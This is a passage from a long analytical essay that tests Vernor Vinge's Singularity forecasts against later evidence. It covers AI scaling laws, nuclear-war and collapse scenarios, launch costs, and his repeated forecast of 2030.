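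The port is good evidence against Legacy Software Forever. Sumner writes that, until very recently, choosing a programming language for a project like Bun was a one-way decision. In 2007 Vinge joked about people finally having time to redo a century of bad software "in a clean and rational way", and added "(Yeah, right.)". Sumner's port was less ambitious than that. He deliberately kept the old architecture and had the model translate file by file, leaving the tidying for later.

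The Bun port is weaker evidence against the symptom about software engineering. A machine wrote the code, but Sumner used a conventional method of written standards, a trial run, independent review and a large set of tests. He spent most of the 11 days watching the output and correcting the process. In April 2005 Vinge had divided future software into programs that people can prove correct, projects that suit an engineering approach, and "Mongo Projects", which people badly want but can only specify vaguely. The Bun port was an engineering project with an unusually exact specification, because the old program defined what the new one should do. Its success shows little about projects where customers expect to recognise what they want only when they see it.

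### Diminishing returns in language models

Language models provide a more direct test of the Counterpoint, because researchers have measured how their performance changes with the computing power used to train them. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known results, called "scaling laws", in 2020. They found that a model's loss, which is its error in predicting the next piece of text, fell smoothly as they increased computing power, data and model size.

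The philosopher Toby Ord argued in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that the smooth curves, which many people in the industry treated as good news, also show very poor returns. In Kaplan's formula, loss is proportional to computing power raised to the power of −0.05, so halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much computing. Ord told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that developers had already managed one such halving. A second would take a million times more computing again, and he doubted that a third would ever be feasible.

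Strictly, this is a power law, not a logarithm. Each millionfold increase in computing doubles accuracy, so accuracy that starts at 1 reaches 2 and then 4, whereas a logarithm that also rose from 1 to 2 would next reach 3. A power law would therefore eventually exceed the ceiling that the Counterpoint sets. But the two curves are hard to tell apart in the range that developers can afford. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a revised scaling law, known as Chinchilla after the model they trained. Ord notes that its curve bends, so that each gain in accuracy takes even more computing than a power law would predict.

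This measure probably exaggerates the problem. Nobody can predict every next word of a text, so some of the loss is unavoidable, and Hoffmann's formula includes a constant for it. As a model's total loss approaches that constant, it barely falls even if the avoidable part is still shrinking by a large percentage.

Test scores show a similar pattern. When OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, it published a chart of the model's accuracy on a difficult mathematics contest for school students. Accuracy rose in nearly a straight line when plotted against computing power on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the amount. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". His rule is close to Murphy's Counterpoint, although he counts data as well as hardware among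 the resources and presented the rule as a reason for optimism.

He could be optimistic because the Counterpoint relates software progress to hardware, not to time. Vinge's version looks bleak if hardware doubles every two years. Ord cites estimates that the computing power used to train leading models was growing fourfold a year, and at that rate the fifteen doublings in the table take seven and a half years instead of thirty. Algorithms were also improving, cutting the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. Ord describes progress as impressive over time, though not per unit of resources.

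The improvement in algorithms also limits what the scaling laws can prove. If programmers can get the same result each year with a third of the computing power they needed the year before, last year's software was well below the best possible. A scaling law describes one family of training methods, while the Counterpoint applies to every method anyone could find. Ord himself points out that the human mind reaches general intelligence without an internet's worth of data, and that somebody may discover a way of learning with much better returns.

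More recent training methods have not removed the problem. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success. Ord (2025), in *How well does RL scale?*, argued that this also scales poorly, and that most of its benefit comes from teaching models to use longer chains of reasoning. Longer reasoning takes more computing every time someone uses the model, so part of the computing burden has moved from training the model to running it.

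### Which kind of effectiveness

The main reply to Ord is that loss and test scores are the wrong measures. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, with faster growth since 2024. At the growth rates Ord cites, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms, doubled about every three and a half months, so time horizons grew roughly as the square root of this adjusted computing power. For the 32,768-fold increase in the table, the square root gives a 181-fold improvement, compared with 2.5-fold in the Counterpoint.

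The comparison is rough because both trends ran over the same years, when many other things changed. Models also now use far more computing per task. But even a much slower rate would be far faster than logarithmic growth.

These findings are compatible. If each doubling of computing power adds one point to a model's score, and each extra point multiplies the length of task it can manage by a fixed amount, then the score grows logarithmically with computing power and the task length grows as a power of it. Altman makes a similar assumption when he claims that the economic value of steadily increasing intelligence grows faster than exponentially. He gives no evidence to establish the rate, and he was asking investors to keep spending.

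Thresholds can have the same effect. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that logarithmic returns matter for everyday use but perhaps not if a $100,000 query can solve an open research problem that a $100 query can't. A proof that is 90 per cent finished may be worth very little, so the last small gain in ability can provide nearly all the value. The post leaves open whether this happens in practice.

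The Counterpoint is therefore approximately true if effectiveness means prediction accuracy or a score on a fixed set of questions, but false so far if it means the length of task a system can complete. Vinge didn't define effectiveness, but he worried that people would be unable to turn hardware into superhuman behaviour. Task length is closer to that than prediction accuracy is, so the Counterpoint has failed on the measure that matters most for his argument. However, the evidence comes largely from software tasks whose results a test can check, and the trend may be weaker for Mongo Projects.

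Even if the software works, diminishing returns could bring on something like the Age of Failed Dreams. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord wrote that steady gains were coming from exponentially increasing inputs, which can't continue forever. By his figures, GPT-3 used about 70 times as much computing as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Two more steps of that size would require nearly 5,000 times as much as GPT-4. Companies can keep going only while each generation earns enough to pay for the next, or while investors believe it will. If they stopped because the next improvement would cost more than customers were willing to pay, demand for hardware would fall as Vinge described.

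The main uncertainty is whether that happens before AI systems can speed up their own development. Ord thinks continued scaling may be enough to produce systems that find better algorithms themselves, though he expects even that process to level off eventually.

### The two trends Vinge recommended watching

In his 2003 notes, Vinge advised readers to watch large software projects and the use of "biological paradigms" on massively networked and parallel computers. Large projects were a poor guide for most of the next twenty years. They kept failing and succeeding much as before, with no sign that language models were coming.

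The advice about biological paradigms was much better. In April 2005 Vinge named neural networks as one example, along with genetic programming, in which programs improve through a kind of natural selection. He said people had worked on such methods for a long time and the hardware might now be "up to the promise". Seven years later a neural network trained on graphics chips won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and language models descend from that approach. Chips with many processors made ordinary programs harder to write, but they were also very well suited to training neural networks, which consists mostly of multiplications that can run at the same time.

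Vinge's list of possible approaches was broad enough that something on it was likely to succeed, and it did not single out neural networks. He suggested that programming might become an exercise in evolution, embryology, teaching or sociology. Teaching has been by far the most important, while evolution has had a much smaller role and embryology none. Sociology has recently become more plausible. Sumner, for example, kept the writing and reviewing of Bun's code separate because he found that a model instance tends to favour code it has written, much as a human programmer does.

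Vinge was also right about how wasteful the new software would be. He predicted that it would make the most extravagant programmers of 2005 "look like Scrooge", and that the source of the waste would be harder to find. Training GPT-4 probably took far more operations than a human brain performs in thirty years, and researchers still can't say which of those operations were necessary.

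## Vinge's futures without a Singularity: nuclear war, a long golden age, cycles of collapse

If the software problem is never solved and the Singularity does not come, humans may have a very long future to plan for. Vinge discussed this possibility on 15 February 2007 in a San Francisco talk for the Long Now Foundation, which encourages people to think in thousands of years. He argued that long-term thinking makes little sense if superhuman minds are coming, because nobody can plan for a world they can't imagine. Without such minds, planning beyond the next fifty years could matter a great deal.

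In his notes, Vinge warned anyone who found the talk out of context that he still considered the Singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome. He could have believed this and still thought a catastrophe more likely. He assumed that nobody ever invents faster-than-light travel, and drew three paths that human history might take, starting from the Age of Failed Dreams.

### A diagram with no time axis

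To show tens of thousands of years before and after the present in one graph, Vinge left out time and plotted technology on the vertical axis against population on the horizontal. Stewart Brand, a co-founder of the foundation, wrote in his summary that Vinge measured technology by the output of the largest single power source people could use. Both axes were logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples.

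| Stage | Largest single power source | Population |
|---|---|---|
| Early humans | 0.3 kilowatts | under 100,000 |
| Steam engines | 1 megawatt | 1 billion |
| 2007 | 13 gigawatts | about 6.6 billion |

From the early humans to the steam engine, power grew about 3,000-fold and population at least 10,000-fold. From steam to 2007, power grew 13,000-fold and population less than sevenfold, so a graph of power against population turns steeply upwards. Vinge thought that much more growth in either would probably be disastrous for civilisation on Earth, because more power also means a greater ability to destroy.

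He remarked that the Black Death barely shows in the line and that humans seem "a steady sort", though he added that we may not have seen the whole story. The logarithmic scale accounts for much of this steadiness. On an axis from 100,000 people to 6.6 billion, the death of half of humanity would move the line only about 6 per cent of the way back. The graph also leaves out time, which hides how long a recovery takes. Europe needed more than a century to regain the population it lost to the Black Death.

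### A Return to MADness

On Vinge's darkest path, countries return to the Cold War doctrine of mutually assured destruction (MAD), in which each side keeps enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other even after a first strike, so neither dares to attack. In Brand's summary, environmental stress drives them back to MAD, and one "bad afternoon" they fight the war. On the diagram, the line runs back across the top because most people die while technology is still near its peak. The survivors fall back to the Stone Age and gradually die out.

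In *MADness*, Vinge (2013) ranked dangers by likelihood multiplied by destructiveness and put war between great powers first. He thought humanity had survived the twentieth century more by luck than wisdom. Political tensions build slowly, as they did before 1914, but automated weapon systems act faster than anyone can think. He also wrote that people fear a few vandals with a terrible weapon, while the policy of mutually assured destruction employs hundreds of thousands of talented people to make a war unsurvivable. He recommended studying how the First World War began, and asked how the risk changes when more than two powers are involved.

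His ranking looks reasonable next to the risk of an asteroid impact, which governments take seriously. Baum (2018) notes in *Resilience to Global Catastrophe* that the US Congress and NASA set up a search for large asteroids in the 1990s, although the chance of a collision was only about one in 500,000 a year. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey on the chance of a nuclear catastrophe that kills more than ten million people by 2045. The median expert said 5 per cent, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) said 1 per cent. Those estimates equal roughly one in 400 and one in 2,000 a year, hundreds of times the asteroid figure. But the war Vinge feared would be much larger than one that kills ten million people, and therefore less likely.

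The legal limits on the largest nuclear arsenals have since lapsed. Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed the New START treaty in 2010. According to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026), it limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, allowed up to 18 inspections a year, and expired in February 2026. Russia offered to keep the limits for another year if Washington did the same. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reports that Washington preferred to seek a better agreement that included China.

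Vinge's question about more than two powers is now practical. China is reluctant to join arms control talks because its arsenal is much smaller. Russia wants any talks to cover British and French weapons, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*, a report based on Russian state media. The report adds that President Emmanuel Macron plans to enlarge France's arsenal and has stopped publishing its size.

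Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026. In *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Blinova (2026) writes that they agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks and reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev made the same declaration in 1985, but their countries did not sign a treaty eliminating any weapons until 1987.

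Vinge expected the public to notice a return to full MAD planning. The end of the treaty is a visible step in that direction, but arsenals are far smaller than they were from 1970 to 1990, the period he called the "narrow passage." The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted about 12,200 warheads worldwide at the start of 2025, down from a peak of about 70,000 in the mid-1980s.

### Whether a nuclear war would end civilisation

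Vinge was sceptical of nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and cool the planet. Five American scientists had set it out in a 1983 paper usually called TTAPS, after their initials. Vinge conceded that the effects of an all-out war were very uncertain.

Climate scientists returned to the question a few months after his talk. Alan Robock, Luke Oman and Georgiy Stenchikov put 150 million tonnes of smoke into a modern climate model. The sun heated the smoke, which rose into the stratosphere, above the rain that would have washed it out. Average temperatures fell by 7 to 8 °C for several years, more than the cooling of the last ice age, and were still 4 °C lower after a decade. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that such a war between the United States and Russia, using 4,400 warheads, about a third of today's total, would cut food supplies enough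 to starve more than five billion people.

These studies assume the smoke is already in the upper atmosphere, and critics doubt that so much would get there. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated the fire from one small bomb in 2018 and found that little of the smoke reached the stratosphere. Robock and two colleagues replied that Reisner's team had modelled a suburb with too little to burn and had stopped the simulation too early. The outcome depends mainly on how much of a modern city would burn and how fiercely, and nobody has a good way to test that. Vinge's doubts about nuclear winter are less well supported than they were in 2007, but his remark about uncertainty still applies. Even in Xia's worst case, more than a billion people survive, so extinction would need some further cause.

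### The Golden Age

Vinge added a second path to balance the pessimism of the first. It resembles *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969), in which the molecular biologist Gunther Stent argued that progress was nearing its end and that people would settle into comfortable leisure. In Vinge's version, the population declines peacefully to about three billion and everyone enjoys a high standard of living. People then have thousands of years to find the insights their ancestors were too busy to notice.

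Much later, both population and power grow a little. Vinge supposed that this civilisation had decided a large happy population was better than a small one, but he admitted one could argue the opposite and suggested people might have tried both. He expected the species to become something greater after 20,000 or 50,000 years, even without a Singularity.

He thought some trends of 2007 supported this path. In his view, people can change their outlook within a generation, and with hope, information and communication, they quickly start behaving more wisely than their leaders. He expected the internet to help, and Brand mentions Wikipedia as an example of the tolerance and sensible self-interest Vinge had in mind. Most of the world is now online, but it is hard to argue that politics has become wiser at the same pace. The population forecast looks more accurate in direction than in size. In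 2024 the United Nations projected a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and a slight decline by 2100, so a fall to three billion would take much longer.

### The Wheel of Time

On the third path, disasters repeatedly cause civilisation to collapse, and people rebuild it. Vinge reasoned that nature is violent and human technology can be terribly destructive, so even the best planning eventually fails. He feared that this path was "much more plausible than The Golden Age". Brand reports that Vinge thought it the most probable of the three, but in the notes Vinge compares it only with the Golden Age.

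He had explained his doubts about lasting golden ages in an interview with Prometheus (1999), a libertarian science fiction magazine. He said that if technology levels off, a utopia may be hard to sustain when there is nowhere else to move to, although he thought a tyranny would be hard to sustain too. In his example, from *A Deepness in the Sky*, a rich, well-educated society keeps making its economy more efficient until it has no slack left and a small breakdown spreads everywhere. Meanwhile, interest groups win special rules for themselves, an idea he credited to an economist whose name he couldn't recall (probably Mancur Olson). The people in the story understand both dangers but still fail to avoid them.

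Vinge admitted that he knew almost nothing about how deep such collapses would be or how long they would last. He cited three works, one of them his own novel, and wrote that he would like "more and better references". The two non-fiction works disagree. Herman Kahn, in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), estimated that the American economy would recover in 20 years after 40 million deaths and in 100 years after 160 million, which was most of the population. Harrison Brown, in *The Challenge of Man's Future* (1954), doubted that industry would ever return, because people had already used up the ores and fuels that were easy to reach.

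There are now more studies of whether humanity could survive and recover from a global catastrophe. In 2014 David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce worked out how people could eat through several years without sunlight, for example by growing mushrooms on dead trees. Luisa Rodriguez (2020) thought a collapse was unlikely to lead directly to extinction, even if only 800,000 people survived. William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), judged recovery very likely but worried, like Brown, that burning the easily mined coal would make it harder. They all reason from history, geology and engineering but have no global industrial collapse to study, so their work reduces Vinge's uncertainty less than its volume suggests.

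In 1999 Vinge thought people could recover from a crash "quite fast", provided that some survived. His reason, given in *The Disaster Stack* (Vinge 2012), was that knowing something can be done makes it much easier to do again. Survivors would not have to discover that vaccines or radio are possible. He also reported an objection from his audience that a large disaster might destroy the trust on which cooperation depends. Vinge granted that this could mean a long detour but still expected a fairly quick return.

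In the essay, Vinge proposed preparing for disasters in three layers. In the first, phones and small base stations, powered partly by car batteries, keep a basic communication network running. In the second, volunteers use this network to build a library of plans for every disaster they can imagine, much as they built Wikipedia. In the third, people at the scene of a disaster use their phones to work out which plan fits and report back what they find. He hoped governments would not suppress these hobbyists, whose research would often look like preparation for an attack. The first layer is the weakest, and he admitted that an electromagnetic pulse would force drastic changes to it.

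### The Machines Stop, and Ubiquitous Law Enforcement

In a scenario that Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, called "The Machines Stop", computing grows exponentially and then collapses. He doubted that bad software would cause this as long as people used many different programs. He worried instead about semiconductors, because nearly identical parts are inside almost everything, and anything that disabled them all would disable almost everything. The best-known threat of this kind is an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of radiation that can damage electronics over a wide area and can come from a nuclear explosion high above the Earth.

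Vinge thought most people happily ignore such risks when a habit keeps bringing greater rewards and the danger is impossible to quantify. He proposed discussing the threats more openly and giving more encouragement to hobbyists who build electronics without semiconductors. He thought these hobbyists might save civilisation, though he did not expect them to save many lives.

No event has tested this scenario. When the United States exploded a nuclear weapon in space in 1962, the pulse put out some streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away, but there were few semiconductors to damage then. The chip shortage of 2021 showed how much industry depends on them, because carmakers had to stop production lines when they ran out of cheap parts. The chips already in use kept working, though. Vinge was right about the dependence, which has grown since 2005, but the chance of everything failing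 at once is still unknown.

In "Ubiquitous Law Enforcement", an idea Vinge had presented at a conference in 1996, the technology keeps working and governments use it to control people. The scenario requires a few more years of hardware progress and some "spectacular (and malignant)" improvements in software. In Reason's *Superhuman Imagination*, an interview from 2007, he said that governments, film studios, writers' unions and moral campaigners shared an interest in using technology to make people "do the right thing". Some of the software now exists. Police forces use face recognition, and language models can process far more messages than human censors could.

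Vinge did not think surveillance would stop the Singularity. He told Reason that governments would have a hard time blocking it, short of blowing up the world, and he found it more plausible that they would pervert it. He also thought government control had a limit, because an economy needs millions of happy and creative people, who must have at least an illusion of freedom. He suggested that this illusion might have to become closer to real freedom than anything any society had yet achieved.

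### Long lives as a remedy

Vinge's main policy proposal was research into extending human life, which he thought might be among the most important work for human survival. Someone who expects to be alive in 500 years has a personal reason to care about the world then, and eventually some people would also remember the distant past. He compared this with the advantage early humans may have gained when some members of the tribe lived to between 35 and 65.

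Vinge rejected the objection that many old people would deaden society, because he meant people whose bodies and minds stay young, and nobody knows what they would be like at a very old age. In 2012 he told Costello, in *A singularity sensation*, published in a Stanford medical magazine, that advice from people aged 200 or 300 would make humanity more stable. He also predicted that vigorous 80-year-olds, who already have most of the money, would radically change society.

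That prediction counts against his proposal. If interest groups slowly strangle a free society, as they do in his novel, members who live for centuries would have more time to entrench themselves. Long-lived rulers might plan further ahead, but they would also be harder to replace. This remains untested, since no one is known to have lived longer than Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 aged 122.

### One experiment, and the case for settlements

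Vinge couldn't answer the questions that mattered most to him: how dangerous mutually assured destruction (MAD) is, whether civilisation can recover from every disaster, and how close technology is to letting one angry person kill everyone. People usually learn about risks from the experience of others. Nobody has to try every drug to learn which ones kill, and people can learn the risks of their diets from the Framingham study, which has followed residents of a Massachusetts town since 1948. But humanity has only one history to learn from. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) said we are "all trapped in one very small place".

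In a Golden Age, people could try different population sizes and longer lives one after another, but they could never be sure that an experiment wouldn't destroy them. Self-sufficient settlements away from Earth would let different societies run such experiments at the same time, and some would survive if others failed. Vinge also answered the usual objections to such settlements.

| Objection | Vinge's answer |
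|---|---|
| Safety in space distracts people from repairing the Earth | Beyond logical debate; in 2008 he added that relying on a kindly Earth ignores twentieth-century science |
| Somebody else may already own the real estate | True; whether we are alone is one of the great practical mysteries |
| Cheap access to space is close to having a weapon of mass destruction | Partly right; he accepted a short-term risk for long-term safety |
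| Nowhere else in the Solar System can support a civilisation, and the stars are too far | Asteroid settlements might become richer than any on Earth, and over thousands of years the stars are not too far |

The last answer is sound on his time scale. A ship travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light would take about 440 years to reach the nearest star system, a short time compared with the 50,000 years of future in his diagrams. Vinge thought that 1980s radio equipment would be enough to keep the settlements in touch, so that dozens or thousands of them, each with its own history, could learn from each other.

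His first answer is poor because the objection is partly about cost, which people can debate. A sealed underground shelter would be far cheaper than a town on Mars and would protect its occupants from many of the same disasters, although it could not survive everything and people would learn little from it about other ways to live. Spreading out also helps only if people stay beyond the reach of each other's weapons. In 2013 Vinge wrote that the threat of MAD would lead his ranking for as long as humans lived in a volume smaller than the scope of their weapons.

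### The price of reaching orbit

All of this required cheaper rockets. In 2007 Vinge put the price of reaching low Earth orbit at $5,000 to $10,000 per kilogram, and wrote that it had not improved since 1980. He called human spaceflight at such prices a "doubly gold-plated sham", because little cargo can go up and every item must be extremely light and reliable, which makes it expensive too. He urged people to reject any large programme for humans in space that did not first aim to cut the price at least tenfold.

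SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, has since cut launch costs by landing its boosters and reusing them. The figures below are based on its advertised prices and those Musk has stated publicly, divided by the weight each rocket can carry. The last column adjusts for inflation.

| | Dollars per kilogram | In 2007 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge's figure | 5,000–10,000 | 5,000–10,000 |
| Vinge's tenfold cut | 500–1,000 | 500–1,000 |
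| Small satellite on a shared flight, 2025 | 6,500 | about 4,100 |
| Whole Falcon 9, booster recovered, 2024 | about 4,000 | about 2,600 |
| Falcon Heavy, two of three boosters recovered, 2018 | about 1,700 | about 1,350 |

The best of these prices is between four and seven times lower than Vinge's, so his condition is close to being met. SpaceX's own costs are lower than its prices. One of its directors said in 2020 that a Falcon 9 launch cost the company about $28 million, which is roughly $1,600 per kilogram at the loads the rocket now carries. Starship, a much larger SpaceX rocket designed to be fully reusable, could bring the price below his target, but by the end of 2025 it had made only test flights.

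Vinge was right to expect little from NASA's Moon programme of the time, the Vision for Space Exploration. The Space Launch System replaced the programme's planned rockets, and NASA's inspector general estimates that it costs $2.2 billion a launch, or about $23,000 per kilogram. Vinge had suggested four better routes to cheap launches: prizes, guaranteed purchases by governments or large companies, a NASA devoted to basic research, and, regrettably, a military arms race. Guaranteed purchases came closest to what happened. In December 2008, three months after SpaceX's first successful launch, NASA promised the company $1.6 billion for twelve cargo flights to the International Space Station.

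Lower launch prices have also changed what people send into space, as Vinge predicted. SpaceX has launched more than 10,000 mass-produced Starlink communication satellites, which would have made little sense at the old prices. Settlement has advanced much less. The space station's crews still depend on deliveries from Earth, and living without outside supplies is hard even on the ground. In 1991 eight people sealed themselves into Biosphere 2, a giant greenhouse in Arizona. The oxygen fell from 21 to about 14 per cent, and the managers had to pump in more. In 1999 Vinge guessed that, at the pace of the time, there would probably be a colony on Mars by 2070 or 2100, and he wished it would go faster.

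## How Vinge restated the date, 1997 to 2018

Vinge repeated his forecast at least seven times between 1997 and 2018, always with 2030 as the latest date. His 1993 essay had also claimed that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, by March 2023, but he did not repeat that claim. He also attached conditions to the forecast that change what would count against it.

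### Seven restatements

Vinge first restated the date in a 1997 interview with the artist Natasha Vita-More. Her husband, the philosopher Max More, quoted it after Vinge's death in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*. According to More, Vinge said that his estimates had not changed, but gave the limits as "before 2004 or after 2030". The 2004 is probably a slip for 2005, by Vinge or by whoever wrote down his answer. Vinge also said that he did not regard the Singularity as certain, only as "one of the more plausible scenarios".

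In a note he added to the 1993 essay ten years later, Vinge wrote that the time range was still "reasonable" but gave no reasons.

Vinge next restated the date in June 2008, in "Signs of the Singularity", an essay that closed a special report in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. The report opened with *The Singularity* (Zorpette and Horgan, 2008). Vinge still said he would be surprised if the Singularity had not happened by 2030, unless a catastrophe stopped it first. He no longer mentioned 2005, which had already passed.

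In *Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview*, from October 2009, McCauley (2009) quoted the essay's line about thirty years, which set a deadline of 2023, and asked whether the world was still on track at roughly the halfway point. Vinge answered with the essay's later deadline instead, saying he had expected the event between 2005 and 2030 and "I think we're 'on track'". He also said he would amend the timeline to exclude "catastrophic alternatives, such as nuclear war".

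Vinge (2010) told an AI conference that July that friends kept asking whether the Singularity was on schedule. He still thought it was the most likely non-catastrophic outcome, and he had not changed his dates. A year later Ottinger (2011), in *A Chat with Vernor Vinge*, asked whether he still expected it "within 20-30 years". Counted from 2011, that meant 2031 to 2041, entirely after Vinge's window. Vinge replied with the year 2030, again barring catastrophes such as a world nuclear war. The interviewer's version of the forecast had already moved, which shows why Vinge had originally given calendar years.

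Vinge last restated the date in Think:Act Magazine's *Should we fear AI and singularity?* (2018), an interview for the consulting firm Roland Berger. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence had not arrived by 2030, "if such a development is possible". He added that only catastrophes that ended civilisation could prevent or postpone it.

Vinge deserves some credit for keeping his date. But 2030 was 33 years away in 1997 and only 12 in 2018, and he never said whether the years in between had made him more or less confident. Suppose he began with a 90 per cent chance of arrival between 2005 and 2030, spread evenly over those 26 years, and a 10 per cent chance that it would come later or never. By the start of 2018, half of the window had passed without the event, which eliminated 45 of the original 100 percentage points. The chance of arrival by 2030 was then 45 out of the remaining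 55, or about 82 per cent. The advances in AI since 2012 might have justified raising it, but Vinge did not make that argument.

### What the two conditions change

The condition about catastrophe was new. In 1993 Vinge considered technical failure and government bans as reasons why the Singularity might not come, but he made no exception for a great war. In replies to critics in 1998, he found self-destruction quite plausible, yet he agreed with the researcher Anders Sandberg that using weapons of mass destruction would probably have little effect on technical progress. By 2008 he evidently thought that a large enough disaster could stop it.

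The forecast can still be falsified despite this condition, because it would be obvious whether civilisation had ended. The wording matters for smaller disasters. For example, a war that destroyed Taiwan's chip factories could delay AI by years but leave most of the world intact. A defender might call that a catastrophe under the 2009 wording, but it wouldn't excuse a failed forecast under the stricter 2018 wording.

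The condition "if such a development is possible" added much less than the one about nuclear war to what Vinge had written in 1993, when he allowed that the Singularity might not happen and said that it would come if it could. But it gives him more protection, because people can observe a nuclear war but cannot observe that something is impossible. If there is no superhuman intelligence by the start of 2031, a defender can always say that perhaps nobody could have built one.

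| Outcome | The forecast without conditions | The forecast as worded in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman intelligence first appears in 2040, with no catastrophe before it | Wrong | Wrong |
| People choose to slow the work down, and it appears after 2030 | Wrong | Wrong |
| A regional war delays it until after 2030 | Wrong | Wrong |
| A catastrophe ends civilisation before 2031 | Wrong | Does not apply |
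| Somebody proves that it is impossible | Wrong | Does not apply |
| It has not appeared, and nobody knows whether it is possible | Wrong | Undecided |

A late arrival of superhuman intelligence would therefore refute the 2018 version most clearly, since it would show that such intelligence had been possible all along. The second and third outcomes count against it because Vinge said that only the end of civilisation could postpone the event, which is a bolder claim than the original.

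The undecided case doesn't necessarily protect him either, because in 2008, as in 1993, he thought people could probably create such an intelligence. If it has not arrived by the start of 2031, and civilisation has survived, he was wrong about either people's ability to create it or the date, though readers can't tell which.

In his 2003 notes Vinge distinguished a hard takeoff, in which the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, from a soft takeoff lasting decades, perhaps more than a century. In 2018 he put the soft takeoff at "years or decades". If machines or enhanced people overtake ordinary people one skill at a time between 2025 and 2045, the forecast would be harder to judge, because there may be no agreed date on which a greater-than-human intelligence came into being.

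### The 1998 symposium

The longest argument about Vinge's timing took place in 1998. Robin Hanson, an economist, thought conversations about the Singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly. His *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* explains that he invited 34 people to comment and thirteen did. Vinge then replied, and a two-week open discussion followed on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for transhumanists.

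Vinge expected superhuman machines within a few decades, and expected them to transform the world within a few years after that. When the discussion opened, Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, called this a radical claim that few people endorsed, and he wanted an argument for it. He thought most thoughtful people would accept a weaker claim, that such machines might appear within a billion years and that their world would be hard to imagine.

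The only argument Hanson could find was Vinge's analogy with evolution, in which minds that run simulations faster also adapt faster. Hanson took this to mean that faster processors bring faster progress. He objected that economic growth had accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that growth had barely changed in the twentieth century even though computers became vastly faster.

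The programmer Hal Finney defended Vinge in a selection of posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). He suggested that computers might have to pass a threshold before they affected growth, and that their total power was still tiny compared with that of human brains but would be far greater within a few decades. Hanson replied that even if growth then followed computing power, the economy would double about every two years, which might not be fast enough for Vinge's scenario. This is a large concession, because the world economy now takes roughly twenty years to double, and one that doubled every two years would grow 32-fold in a decade.

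Hanson thought that Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a well-known writer on the dangers of AI, had come nearest to a coherent argument for explosive growth. Yudkowsky described a runaway in which computers take over the research that speeds up computers, so that each doubling of speed takes half as long as the one before. Hanson objected that adding researchers had never worked like this, and said he would not expect hardware to improve twice as fast if the number of people in computer research doubled next year. He asked whether anyone had figures. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues reported that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Their result supports Hanson, although it concerns human researchers, whose numbers nobody can double every few months.

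Max More also disputed how fast the transition would be. He had no doubt that people would one day build human-level AI, but he didn't see why it should quickly make something much smarter when human-level scientists had not. Even a very fast mind would have to wait for experimental results and work with slower people and companies. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity".

Vinge noticed that these critics differed from most people he met, who doubted that a machine could ever equal a human. The critics accepted that it could, but doubted what would come next. Their objections therefore do little to weaken the date, which depends only on when a superhuman mind first appears.

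Vinge also argued against his own date. He asked readers to imagine that it was 2050, nothing had happened, and they had to explain why this had been obvious all along. His own explanation was Murphy's Counterpoint, the rule that software improves only with the logarithm of hardware, which he had thought of well before his 2003 notes. He admitted that the rule was "a bungle" because he had given no way to measure the effectiveness of software.

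On 16 September Vinge posted a ranking of the outcomes, while calling it foolish to bet:

1. a very hard takeoff through large numbers of small networked devices;
2. no Singularity, because people never learn to manage complex software;
3. intelligence amplification, tied with "Metaman", the writer Gregory Stock's name for humanity and its technology acting as one organism.

He left the fifth place blank. This ranking is the best evidence of how surprised he would have been if the Singularity had not happened. If he had given "no Singularity" only a 5 per cent chance, each outcome below it could have had at most 5 per cent. Unless the blank stood for several outcomes, he would then have given at least 80 per cent to one very specific scenario, which seems too confident for someone who thought betting foolish. He probably considered failure more likely than "I'll be surprised" suggests.

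In the same message, Vinge grouped a Singularity that nobody could recognise with no Singularity at all. Another participant, Damien Sullivan, argued that large companies were already superhuman intelligences, since they make things no single person can understand. By Vinge's classification, an event that people could identify only through an argument like Sullivan's would not fulfil the forecast.

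Hanson was not satisfied, and wrote that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon superhumans would arrive and how fast change would follow, but was "not willing to elaborate on or defend them". This was a little harsh, since Vinge had offered the hardware trend to support the timing and the evolutionary analogy to support the speed of change, though neither gave Hanson a rate he could check.

### The IEEE Spectrum debate

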